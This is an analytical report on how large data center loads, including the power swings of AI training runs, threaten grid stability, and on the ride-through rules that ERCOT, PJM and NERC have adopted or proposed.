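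In July 2024, losing 1,500 MW of demand raised grid frequency only about 12% of the way from 60 to 60.4 Hz, but voltage rose enough that operators had to switch off capacitor banks. Switching them off took seven minutes, while an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can react to high voltage in milliseconds. In July 2026, some of the banks disconnected automatically, which is faster but less predictable.

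Nearby generators can respond much faster than an operator. A generator lowers the voltage around it by weakening its rotor's magnetic field so that it absorbs reactive power, as plants near the July 2026 event did. It can only absorb so much, because a rotor with too weak a field can slip out of step with the grid. The generator also has to be running, so the same loss of demand could raise the voltage more on a night when nearby plants are switched off.

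For this reason, voltage has no equivalent of the megawatts-per-hertz ratio. The 2026 loss was two and a half times as large as the 2024 loss, yet the voltages PJM charted at six stations seem to have been no higher than in 2024. The lost load was spread over two counties, and the banks and generators reacted quickly. If high voltage caused the last 1,099 MW to drop off the grid, then the first wave of losses was enough to trigger a second, and in that sense the voltage limit in Virginia is already below 3,800 MW.

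In Kang's simulations of one severe fault in West Texas, by contrast, a larger loss of load worsened only the frequency response, and the voltage response was good throughout. The load that briefly stopped drawing power ranged from 1,750 to 7,251 MW, depending on the voltage at which sites were allowed to stop. The sites came back after the fault, and they were spread over a much larger area than northern Virginia. The tighter limit may well be frequency in Texas and voltage in Virginia.

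### Why stronger lines are not enough

When a voltage sag causes the loss of demand, a utility could try to make the sag smaller. ERCOT tested this in a study of the grid in 2030 and 2031, presented in October 2025 (Kang 2025, *Status Updates*). The study covered West Texas and the Panhandle, with about 11,300 MW of large electronic loads. Engineers tested a fault at more than 370 buses, chose about 24 locations where the loss was large, and simulated more than 640 events there. They assumed that a site disconnected and stayed off if its voltage fell to 0.7 pu for 20 milliseconds.

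Synchronous condensers and E-STATCOMs might help. A synchronous condenser is a spinning machine, like a generator without a turbine, that supports the voltage. An E-STATCOM does the same with electronics and some stored energy. Kang's slides list 19 events for each case, and the table below compares them with both of ERCOT's limits.

| Case | Largest loss | Events above 2,600 MW | Events above 3,200 MW |
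|---|---|---|---|
| Planned grid | 6,452 MW | 15 | 15 |
| Without six approved condensers | 6,544 MW | 19 | 15 |
| Five more condensers | 6,451 MW | 14 | 13 |
| 152 E-STATCOMs | 5,150 MW | 4 | 4 |
| 387 E-STATCOMs | 2,997 MW | 4 | 0 |
| Sites wait 70 milliseconds | 0 MW | 0 | 0 |

The five extra condensers made almost no difference to the worst events. The E-STATCOMs made a large difference, and 387 of them, one at every 345,000-volt bus in the study area, would have brought every listed event within the later 3,200 MW limit. Kang's slides describe this as "absurd amounts of added devices". Equipment alone could therefore solve the problem, but only in a quantity that nobody would build.

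Near a fault, the voltage is close to zero whatever equipment the utility has installed. Stronger voltage support shrinks the area where voltage sags, but ERCOT (2025) noted that this benefit declines as more large loads connect inside that area. New transmission lines can even be counterproductive. They strengthen the grid overall but bring sites electrically closer to the fault, so the voltage at those sites can still fall a long way.

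Changing the loads worked far better. When sites waited 70 milliseconds before disconnecting, instead of 20, the loss fell to zero in every listed event, presumably because the breakers had already cleared the fault. A real rule would probably need a longer wait. ERCOT's *FAQ* gives the normal clearing time on its network as four to seven cycles, or 67 to 117 milliseconds, so a site that waited 70 would still disconnect during many of the faults that take longer to clear.

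## What AI workloads change for the grid

The load losses in Virginia and Texas were reactions by data centers and mines to faults on the grid. Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even without a fault, because the site's power demand may rise and fall by tens of megawatts every few seconds. AI companies also put more of their computing in very large campuses, and training halls may have less backup power than cloud halls.

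### Why power swings during training

Developers train a large model on tens of thousands of GPUs that work in lockstep. In each iteration, every GPU processes its own portion of the data and calculates how the model should change. The GPUs then exchange results, and none can start the next iteration until all have finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. Power also drops when the run pauses to save its progress.

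An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times, so their ups and downs mostly cancel out, but in a training run they add up. A run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, according to the Stanford study *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, based on 700 watts per chip at full power, about 100 when idle, and a 10% loss in the power supplies. This assumes that every chip drops to idle at the same moment, so it is close to an upper bound for that number of chips. Shamseldein and colleagues cite a NERC range of tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW.

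How often power dips varies from run to run. In Microsoft's production data, the dips came at intervals of about one second to tens of seconds, with most of the power variation at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. In the measured trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the deepest dips were about 22 seconds apart.

Inference (running a finished model to answer users) does not create similar patterns across a whole facility, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Power use on a single machine can still change sharply. In one test in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), the sharpest one-second changes in power were about 20 times as large during a burst of uneven requests as under steady traffic. Bursts across thousands of machines serving different users should largely average out, unless something makes all the users act at once.

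### Swings that resonate

Small pushes repeated at an object's natural frequency can build up a large motion. A power grid has several kinds of natural frequency. Below about 1 Hz, groups of generators at opposite ends of long lines can sway against each other. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighboring generators can do the same, even within one power station. From roughly 5 Hz upward, the turbines and generator on a single shaft can twist against one another.

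Training mostly falls into the two lower bands. A January 2019 event on the Eastern Interconnection gives an idea of what a sustained oscillation in those bands can do. The output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 MW, and the oscillation continued until operators took the unit off the grid. Jensen and colleagues describe the source as a load and write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues identify it as a generating unit and write that the event caused no serious disruption. The 200 MW swing was about three times the swing calculated for a training run on 100,000 H100s.

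The shafts are the bigger worry because they can suffer permanent damage. Shamseldein and colleagues warn that sustained swings of more than 1% to 2% of a generator's rated power create a credible risk of early failure. Metal fatigue builds up with both the number and the size of the cycles. A load that dips every five seconds puts a nearby generator through about 17,000 cycles a day, and a training run can last for months.

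The same load disturbs a weak grid more than a strong one. In simulations by Shamseldein and colleagues, a generator on a weak grid absorbed more of a load's fluctuation than one on a strong grid, because fewer machines were close enough to share it. Slow changes in load caused little trouble, while fast ones set off large oscillations.

### ERCOT's warning about generator damage

ERCOT hired the Canadian consultancy Electranix to find out how much a training load could damage a generator. Electranix's *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines* (2025) simulates a large load that shares a connection point with a 100 MW generator whose shaft has a natural frequency of 12 Hz. The simulations first used a load that switched between 25 and 100 MW, then a waveform that imitated a measured training run.

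| Simulated load | Swing at the load | Swing at the generator | Alternating torque on the shaft |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off, 2 Hz | 77 MW | 33 MW | 23% of rated torque |
| On-off, 12 Hz | 78 MW | 12 MW | 512% |
| Imitation of a training run | 86 MW | 6 MW | 4% |
| The same run with a 12 Hz component added | 89 MW | 8 MW | 99% |

A load switching on and off at 12 Hz moved the generator's output about a third as much as a 2 Hz load did, but it twisted the shaft 22 times as hard. An operator watching only megawatts would have thought the 2 Hz load was the more dangerous one. Moving the generator electrically further from the load cut the torque by more than half at 2 Hz but only by about a tenth at 12 Hz.

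The third row is the reassuring one, since it is the closest to a real training run. In *Understanding Risks to Synchronous Machines Due to Load Variability* (2026), Andrew Isaacs, a vice-president of Electranix, wrote that the worst case is possible, because nobody will guarantee what future GPU loads will look like, but he questioned whether it is likely. A load builds up a large twist only if it matches the shaft's frequency and keeps its timing for long enough. Isaacs asked for help estimating how often real loads do that.

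ERCOT still wants a limit. Its engineers explain the method in Zhang and Rose (2026), *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*:

allowable swing at the generator = torque the shaft can endure / amplification

In ERCOT's example, a shaft can endure an alternating torque of 10% of its rating indefinitely, and resonance amplifies the swing tenfold. The generator's output should therefore vary by no more than 1%, or 1 MW for a 100 MW machine. ERCOT then calculates how large a power swing at the data center would cause that much variation at the most exposed generator nearby.

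In Electranix's results, the effect of a load depended heavily on the amplification, which was about 12 in the last row of the table, 43 for the 12 Hz on-off load, and only about 0.7 for the imitated training run. That run exceeded the 1 MW limit six times over but stayed well within the 10% torque limit, so a rule written in megawatts will restrict many harmless loads. ERCOT doesn't have the data for a more precise rule. Generator owners could not tell it how much variation their machines tolerate, and a software change can alter a data center's load pattern overnight.

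ERCOT warned that unrestricted load variation "could cause catastrophic generator damage" (Zhang and Rose, 2026, *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*). It simulated swings of different sizes at every ERCOT bus of 100,000 volts or more, using the 1% limit, and found that the number of affected power stations rose steeply as the swings grew. ERCOT therefore proposed that a load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. By June, the proposed limit covered variation between 0.1 and 55 Hz (Zhang and Rose, 2026, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*). It was still a proposal that summer (Texas RE, *Large Load Development*).

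The limit is the same for a 75 MW site and a 1,000 MW one, because a generator's shaft responds to the absolute size of the power swing. Data centers connected at the same place also share the limit, so if one already uses all the variation that a nearby generator can tolerate, the next one has to keep its power draw almost constant.

### Oscillations on record

NERC issued its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after observing sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Neither document identifies the oscillations or gives their size, but engineers have published details of several.

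The best-documented oscillation happened in Texas in October 2024. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) identifies the site only as a large electronic load. Its power draw began to oscillate when it reached about 320 MW. ERCOT's monitors first showed a swing of 25 MW at 7.5 Hz, but faster recorders later showed that the true frequency was 23 Hz, and a test on 1 November measured a swing of 50 MW from peak to trough. Shamseldein and colleagues put the swing at about 37 MW. Instruments that take 30 samples a second would show a 23 Hz swing as one of about 7 Hz, which would explain the wrong first reading. ERCOT has since said that it may need faster monitors.

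The grid there was strong and no line was out of service. Fan and colleagues traced the oscillation to the control loops in the site's power supplies. When a supply draws more current, the grid voltage dips slightly, which makes the supply draw even more. This feedback grows with the square of the current, so halving the load cuts it to a quarter, which explains why the oscillation stopped at lower power. New firmware fixed the problem. Fan and colleagues reproduced the event with a model of a cryptocurrency miner, and their account gives no evidence that AI training was involved.

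Dominion had a different problem in a part of its network with many data centers. Voltage at a 115,000-volt substation oscillated at 14.7 Hz, with a peak-to-trough swing of 4%, after four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output. Analysis of the measurements attributed the oscillation to the data centers' UPS systems. Meta saw oscillations in its data centers as early as 2017, again because of a control loop, this time in the servers' power supplies.

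These cases came from power electronics that any data center might use. The closest match to a training rhythm is another Dominion case, in which power swings appeared at a data center's substation after a line outage and looked like grid instability. Vanfretti (2026) examined longer records and concluded that the load itself was cycling, which is consistent with AI training but also with other repetitive work. So there is real evidence that data centers can make a grid oscillate, but the evidence for damage from training comes mostly from simulations.

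### Smoothing the load, and what it costs

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the power draw of a training run. One is software that gives the GPUs filler work during lulls, which is fairly quick to deploy because it needs no new hardware. Their version, Firefly, monitors each GPU and runs matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. It reads GPU activity every millisecond. Standard power readings arrive every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to counter a 20 Hz swing because that requires acting every 50 milliseconds. Firefly slowed the training run by less than 5%, but the monitoring tied up many processor cores, the filler work wasted energy, and a crash in the filler work could bring down the real job.

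Companies use such software anyway. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a filler program that ran on a region-scale training cluster and that users switch on with a single setting. Oracle chose software because it could test it quickly on machines it already owned, according to *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

Newer NVIDIA chips can smooth their own power draw. The operator sets a minimum power level, a maximum rate of change, and a delay before the chip powers down after its work stops. With the minimum at 90% of rated power, a simulated training run used 10.5% more energy. For a job that averages 100 MW, that is about 10 MW of extra power on average. The feature also has a limited lifespan. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, while Oracle estimates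 one to two years, depending on use.

Even then, the chip's power draw can vary between 90% and 110% of its rating, so 100,000 chips rated at 700 watts could swing by 14 MW, more than ERCOT's proposed limit of 10 MW.

Batteries avoid the waste by charging in the lulls and discharging in the peaks. Jensen and colleagues built a unit that sits between a rack and its power feed. Capacitors and inductors absorb fluctuations shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles the rest, so an 80% drop in the rack's power draw reaches the grid spread over tens of seconds. The unit works without coordinating with the training software. The prototype was rated at 10 kilowatts, but an AI rack can draw more than 100.

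Smoothing the start and end of a run takes far more storage than smoothing the regular swings during it. Covering a 28 MW lull for one second takes about 8 kilowatt-hours. If the same 35 MW run stopped abruptly and the site had to ramp down at 10 MW a minute, the batteries would have to absorb about 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Choukse and colleagues doubt that installing that much storage in the racks is worth the cost for such rare events. They recommend rack batteries for the regular swings and the chips' own controls for starts and stops.

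Another option is a large battery for the whole site. *Managing Risks from Large Digital Loads* (2025) reports that some of the largest data centers have installed Tesla's Megapacks to smooth AI loads and help the site stay connected during voltage sags. Jensen and colleagues object that a central battery is costly, leaves the building's internal wiring exposed to power swings, and exposes the grid to the full swings if it fails.

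As a last resort, Choukse and colleagues suggest a monitor that would slow the computing or disconnect circuits if it detected a dangerous frequency. This would protect the shafts by cutting load, but on a large campus the lost load could itself be a problem.

The technical fixes exist, but deciding who pays for them is harder. To smooth its power draw, a data center has to use more energy, add hardware or run more slowly, while the benefit goes to the owner of a nearby generator. Data centers had much the same incentives when they set their UPS units to disconnect from the grid early.

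### One campus as a single large loss

Many new sites will draw 500 to 1,500 MW, according to ESIG. The July 2026 event took about 3,800 MW off the grid because data centers across two Virginia counties reacted together. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus alone would draw 2,700 to 3,400 MW, including cooling and other overhead, if it reaches the size Epoch AI forecasts for 2028.

Larger sites raise the chance of a large loss more than correlation between small sites does. In the earlier example, a region had 60 sites of 50 MW, each with a 5% chance of disconnecting during a fault. If three independent campuses of 1,000 MW replace them, the average loss is still 150 MW per fault, but the chance of losing at least 1,000 MW rises from 1 in 175 billion to about 1 in 7. With a 10% shared cause, the 60 small sites would lose that much in 1 fault in 200. The 5% is illustrative, and a well-built campus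 might do far better, but one owner's mistake could then disconnect 1,000 MW.

The Texas grid has less room for such load losses than the eastern grid. Two campuses of 1,600 MW would together reach ERCOT's current load-loss limit of 3,200 MW, and two of 1,300 MW would have reached the earlier limit of 2,600 MW.

A campus can also drop its load with no fault on the grid. When a training run crashes or stalls, its GPUs fall idle together. GPUs use more than half of a modern AI server's power, so if one run filled 1,000 MW of servers, an 80% drop in GPU power would cut demand by at least 400 MW within moments. Ride-through settings would not help, because the voltage would not have sagged. According to NVIDIA, generators can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a change in demand, which is why its chips have ramp limits and a stop delay.

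In its *NPRR Comments* (2026), filed with ERCOT, the Data Center Coalition objected to rules that single out its industry, arguing that requirements should depend on the size of a load and not on how the customer uses the electricity. This is right for the loss of a whole site, since losing a data center affects the grid in the same way as losing a steel mill of the same size. The argument is weaker for power swings. Cyclic industrial processes have also long caused oscillations, but few factories cycle as fast as a training run or at this scale.

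### Backup power in training halls

The direct evidence that training halls have less backup comes from Meier and colleagues, who report, without giving a count, that such sites often leave out the UPS for their servers. The Data Center Coalition supports the weaker claim that designs differ. It told ERCOT that sites built for large language models and sites that host other companies' servers have different obligations to clients and differ in how well they ride through disturbances, but it gave no figures and did not rank them.

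In a training hall without a UPS, lockstep computing could make a voltage sag worse for the grid. If a sag stops the servers in one part of the building, the rest can't finish the iteration and wait at low power, so the site loses much of its remaining load as well. A cloud hall hit in the same way would lose only the affected racks. The training site's demand would return when engineers restarted the run, whereas an ordinary UPS typically returns its load within seconds. This is an inference from how training works, because none of the published events has been identified as involving a training hall.

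Leaving out the UPS might have one advantage, because it also removes any disturbance counter that would hold the UPS on battery. The site's cooling system and generators may still have controls of their own.

### Correlation between sites

ERCOT's engineers warned in Zhang and Rose (2026), *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, that power variations at several sites may be correlated and add up to a larger swing, but they gave no example. Separate training runs would not be expected to synchronize, even on identical hardware, because each has its own iteration length and interruptions. If ten sites each swung by 50 MW at unrelated times, the combined swing would typically be about 160 MW, compared with 500 MW if they moved together.

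On present evidence, AI mainly makes each data center larger and its power demand change faster, and does less to make separate sites fail together. The settings that made Virginia's data centers disconnect from the grid simultaneously had nothing to do with AI. Identical power supplies could make several AI sites unstable in the same way, as the Texas firmware fault suggests, but shared equipment is already a known source of correlated failure.

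The exception is a single run spread over several sites. Choukse and colleagues note that the machines in one job can already fill multiple data centers on the same grid. Those sites would compute and pause in step, so their swings in power demand would add up in full. A voltage sag at one site could also idle the others, including those too far away for the sag to reach.

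## Rules that require data centers to stay connected

In ERCOT's simulations, changing how data centers respond to a voltage sag worked far better than adding equipment to the grid. Owners gain little from making that change voluntarily, so regulators and grid operators have started to require data centers to ride through sags. Texas has had a binding rule since 1 August 2026, PJM wants one from January 2027, and NERC plans to start on a national standard in 2027. These rules bear on premise 3, that present remedies will not remove the danger in time. Their effect depends largely on which sites they exempt and how quickly owners can change equipment already in their buildings.

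### What the Texas rule demands

ERCOT proposed its rule, Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request (NOGRR) 282, on 14 November 2025. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it on 9 July 2026, 13 days before the largest Virginia event. ERCOT's original wording covered large loads (75 MW or more in Texas) if at least half of their demand came from computing.

The final text, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), sets the minimum time a site must stay connected at each voltage, measured where the site joins the grid.

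| Voltage | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 pu | None |
| 1.10 to 1.20 pu | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 pu | No limit |
| 0.80 to 0.90 pu | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.80 pu | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to 0.50 pu | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 0.35 pu | 0.15 seconds |

A connected site may still draw less power during the sag. Between 0.8 and 0.9 pu, it must keep drawing from the grid but may cut its demand in proportion to the drop in voltage. Below 0.5 pu, it may stop drawing power. In both cases, it must return to 90% of its demand before the sag within two seconds of the voltage rising above 0.9 pu.

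When the voltage is between 0.5 and 0.8 pu, sites that complete their connection agreements after 1 January 2028 must either keep drawing electricity in proportion to the voltage or switch to another supply and be back at 90% within half a second. Sites that complete their agreements earlier must do this only if their equipment can.

A fully loaded UPS with Schneider's older typical settings would need ten seconds to return to 90%, five times the time allowed. With the newer firmware, it would take 0.3 seconds.

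The rule also bans disturbance counters that move a site to backup power solely because a certain number of sags has occurred. If a site's equipment needs such a counter, the counter must tolerate at least six sags in 90 seconds. The Virginia faults of 2024 and 2026 each produced six sags in about 81 seconds, so this minimum just covers Dominion's reclosing sequence, and one more reclosing attempt would exceed it.

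Those sags would also have been well within the ride-through times in the table, since the ones in 2024 lasted at most 66 milliseconds. A stuck breaker can make a fault last longer, as in Far West Texas in 2022, when a fault lasted about 317 milliseconds. Any data center whose voltage fell below 0.5 pu during that fault could have disconnected without breaking the rule.

Until 2028, Texas rules allow a site to disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 pu for at least five seconds and its equipment needs protection. In July 2024, voltage in northern Virginia came close to that level, and operators needed minutes to bring it down. A slightly worse event in Texas could therefore still lead to a second wave of disconnections that the rules permit.

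A site that fails to ride through faces no immediate penalty. Its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and another 180 to carry it out, and ERCOT can allow more time. If ERCOT judges that the site poses an imminent risk, it can order the site to disconnect until the owner shows that the problem is fixed.

### How much load stays exempt

The rule exempts sites that were operating, or had ERCOT's approval to switch on, by 14 November 2025. It also exempts projects whose owners had by then signed their connection agreements, put up the money and told the utility to start building, if ERCOT had approved the project's study. Some projects outside that study process are exempt if they switch on by the end of 2026. A site loses its exemption if the owner later makes a large enough modification.

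ERCOT has not published a total for the exempt computing load, but it is probably between 5,000 and 22,000 MW. The upper figure comes from the planning studies ERCOT had approved by November 2025, which covered 22,073 MW of large loads, mostly data centers and cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT acknowledged that much of this load could be exempt. The total leaves out some older projects, so it is only an approximate upper bound. The lower figure is based on the large loads operating in February 2026, which totaled about 5,700 MW and included some industrial load.

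Even 5,000 MW exceeds ERCOT's load-loss limit of 3,200 MW, although no single fault would affect all 5,000 MW. By March 2026 the approved total had grown to 25,657 MW. The rule might apply only to the 3,584 MW that ERCOT had approved since November, or 14% of the total.

The industry wanted a later cutoff. The Data Center Coalition first asked for 1 January 2027 and then for 30 June 2026, and the power company Vistra suggested 10 July 2026. ERCOT refused because a later date would have exempted thousands more megawatts, and it would then have had to restrict large loads more often to stay under the limit. Those restrictions may indirectly push exempt owners to upgrade, since upgrading is not required of them but would let them avoid the restrictions.

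### ERCOT's tests

Kang tested the proposed table on the West Texas model, using more than 30 of the severe faults that caused large losses in the earlier transmission study. Every simulated site with the required capability rode through the faults. This shows that the table covers the voltage sags such faults produce when breakers work normally, but not that real equipment can do what the model assumes.

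Kang's team then varied the voltage below which sites could stop drawing power, under one critical fault. The third column below shows how fast frequency would start to rise if nothing else responded, calculated from the grid's stored energy of about 201 GW-s and counting only the sites that stopped completely.

| Sites stop drawing below | Load that paused | Initial rise in frequency | Frequency response in the simulation |
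|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 pu | 7,251 MW | 1.08 Hz per second | Worse |
| 0.5 pu | 3,100 MW | 0.46 Hz per second | Good |
| 0.2 pu | 1,750 MW | 0.26 Hz per second | Good |

ERCOT took these results as support for a threshold of 0.5 pu. The final text weakens that threshold by letting sites that sign before 2028 stop drawing power whenever voltage falls below 0.8 pu, if their equipment can't do better. If most of these sites need that allowance, the first row is the better guide to what will happen in Texas for the next few years. The load would still return within two seconds, whereas some Virginia sites took hours in 2024.

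### The industry's objections

Opponents filed more than a dozen sets of comments while the proposal was under review. Their most basic objection was that backup power is not meant to support the grid. In February 2026 the Data Center Coalition told ERCOT that UPS systems protect equipment and are "not a failsafe for grid operations", and that even state-of-the-art sites typically have backup for only part of their load. It proposed that the rule cover half of each site's demand, and later raised that share to 70%. ERCOT declined because any demand the rule left out would add to the load lost in an event.

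The coalition is right about the purpose of a UPS, which is also why a rule is needed. Its point about missing backup is harder to answer. A site without a UPS, such as some training halls, can satisfy the table by staying connected, but if its servers crash in a deep sag, it can't return to 90% of its demand two seconds later.

In March the coalition told ERCOT that over 90% of transmission faults leave a site's voltage above 0.35 pu. For deeper sags, it proposed requiring sites to stay connected for only 20 milliseconds. Fast breakers take at least 33 milliseconds to clear a fault, so any site whose voltage fell below 0.35 pu could have disconnected before the fault cleared. ERCOT rejected the change and replied that federal planning standards require it to prepare for such faults. The 2024 event in Virginia also suggests that deep sags are less rare than the coalition implied, because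 one failed arrestor pulled the voltage down to about 0.35 pu across a wide area.

**Cooling.** ERCOT conceded more on cooling than on any other objection. It agreed that cooling may trip below 0.35 pu, though it said it had not seen much cooling load trip in typical events. In August, after the rule had taken effect, the coalition told ERCOT that the variable-speed drives on fans, pumps and chillers have no stored energy of their own, and that many shut down below about 0.7 pu to protect their electronics. The rule therefore requires cooling to stay on between 0.35 and 0.7 pu, a range in which much existing equipment can't.

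A site has to return to 90% of its earlier demand, so whether it can lose all its cooling in a moderate voltage sag and still pass depends on how much of its load goes to things other than computing. That share is about 8% at Google's average efficiency, which is small enough for the site to pass. At the industry's average it is about 36%, and a site that lost all its cooling would fail.

A proposed amendment, NOGRR 289, would give owners another 365 days to make their cooling equipment comply. The coalition supports it and wants the 365 days to run separately for each phase of a campus, with further extensions when manufacturers are late. The proposal was still open for comment in August.

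Google made the most detailed case that compliance would be expensive and slow. It told ERCOT that after a severe nearby fault, most of its sites could restore their load within about eight seconds, but not within two. Meeting the whole standard could mean adding many capacitors, and the rush of current to recharge them might trip breakers inside the building. Google expected "multi-billion dollar redesigns" that would take years, and it complained that suppliers had mostly demonstrated their alternatives only in tests.

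The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, said dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per MW, according to Utility Dive. At that rate, batteries for a 100 MW mine would cost more than $160 million.

ERCOT addressed concerns about cost mainly through the exemption, which spares sites whose owners had already committed their money. It also loosened several requirements at the industry's request. It cut the time that sites must tolerate high voltage from two seconds to one, and raised the current a site may draw during a voltage sag from 125% to 150% of its normal maximum. The extra current lets a site hold its power constant without a battery until voltage falls to about 0.67 pu.

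ERCOT kept the two-second limit on return time. Its simulations compared only one second with two, so they don't show how much harm eight seconds would do. ERCOT should have tested Google's request for the longer time. The coalition's broader claim that the technology "simply has not been developed yet" is too strong. Schneider sells a UPS with suitable firmware, and the data center in New Mexico rode through a long sag to half voltage. That site might still have broken the Texas rule, because its current doubled and the limit is 150%.

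**Sag counting.** The coalition defended counters by arguing that repeated sags can also come from a failing transformer or cable near the site, in which case the site should move to backup. It wanted an exception for counters that owners had coordinated with the utility's reclosing. ERCOT instead offered the minimum of six sags in 90 seconds, which still allows a counter to respond to a longer series.

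The coalition objected that the rule covers only data centers and mines, although other industries also drop load during faults. ERCOT said it intends to propose separate requirements for other large loads, as it already has for different kinds of power station. ERCOT had counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which computational loads of at least 100 MW tripped. The coalition also wanted ERCOT to rely more on the grid itself, noting that ERCOT had raised its load-loss limit in December 2025 because of new batteries. The new limit was 3,400 MW according to the coalition and 3,200 MW according to ERCOT. Batteries help, but Kang's earlier study had shown that solving the problem with grid equipment alone would take an impractically large amount of it.

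The last objection was that ERCOT has no power over electricity customers. Texas law lists the companies that must follow ERCOT's reliability rules, such as utilities, retailers and generators, and customers are not on the list. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large industrial users, argued that the omission was deliberate. It warned that ERCOT could next "tell homeowners what type of air conditioning units to buy", and proposed replacing the word "requirements" with "guidance" throughout.

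ERCOT replied that the same law gives it a general duty to ensure the grid's reliability, and called the example of home air conditioners a straw man. It added that the scheduling companies that trade on behalf of generators and retailers are also missing from the list but have followed its rules since the market began. A senior lawyer on the commission's staff agreed that "delegated authority is sufficient".

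ERCOT's argument based on the scheduling companies is good, because the opponents' reading would undo rules that nobody disputes. But the opponents raised a real question about how far a general duty extends, and only a court could settle it. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers asked to intervene the day before the commission's unanimous vote. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

Two industrial companies, Air Liquide and the steelmaker CMC, cast the only votes against the rule in ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee. Neither is in the computing business, and neither explained its vote. They may have been thinking of the requirements ERCOT plans for electricity users other than data centers.

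### PJM's proposal and the Virginia utilities

PJM, the grid that has had the largest events, still has no ride-through rule of its own. On 18 June 2026, a month before the 3,800 MW loss, FERC ordered PJM to show whether its terms of service dealt adequately with large loads, and noted that the terms contained no ride-through requirements. After the July loss, David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called operating this way "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

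The rule PJM proposed to FERC on 16 November would cover computational loads of 50 MW or more and start on 16 January 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). New sites would have to comply before they connect. Existing sites would have one year from that date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load, so the rule would demand much more of existing owners than Texas does.

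PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) proposes technical requirements close to those in Texas. Sites would have to return to 90% of their demand within two seconds and could not use a counter that tolerates fewer than six sags in 90 seconds. The draft is stricter for the deepest sags, which sites would have to ride through for 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.15 in Texas. It would also let PJM order an existing site to comply within 90 days if the site was contributing to a cascading loss of load or a similar problem. PJM is exploring extensions to the deadlines, according to two footnotes in the draft.

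PJM says the rule would have mitigated the July event, and a rough calculation supports this. With six sags and a return within two seconds of each, a compliant site would have been partly or wholly off the grid for about ten seconds in total. Some load actually stayed off for up to half an hour. The second wave might not have happened either, because the voltages on PJM's charts were within the range where the rule would require sites to run normally, however long the voltage lasted. Most sites would still have dropped out briefly at each sag, causing a few sharp surpluses of power instead of one long one.

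Size thresholds could leave a gap. The connection points that lost load in July 2024 lost about 25 MW each on average, so many of those sites might fall below 50 MW if each connection point counted separately. PJM's draft refers to loads that "aggregate" to 50 MW, which may cover campuses with several connections, but a cluster of small, separately owned buildings could be exempt and still react together.

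*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the requirements set by individual utilities in PJM's territory. Dominion requires customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which matches the 2024 sequence in Virginia. A site built exactly to that minimum might still have disconnected after the tree strike of February 2025, when breakers took about 98 milliseconds to clear the fault. AEP requires customers to ride through only two consecutive excursions, so a site set to disconnect on the third, like those in Virginia in 2024, would comply. PJM's rule would override either utility's minimum where that minimum is weaker.

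MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has drafted a similar table with a return time of one second. Google called a two-second return time unworkable in Texas. If MISO adopts its draft, data center designers will have a reason to build for the strictest region.

### The national standard

NERC first tried alerts. In September 2025 it issued a recommendation to the industry on connecting and studying large loads, and in May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which lists "essential actions". The May alert put no duty on data centers. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), it went to companies already on NERC's register, such as utilities and grid operators, which had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August.

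To regulate data centers directly, NERC has to register them. It has proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order of 16 July, endorsed NERC's plan but set deadlines because the commission wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could give. The first set of standards and the registration rules are due by 31 December 2026, and a plan for the next set of standards is due by 1 March 2027.

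NERC has kept ahead of the first deadline. The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They cover loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

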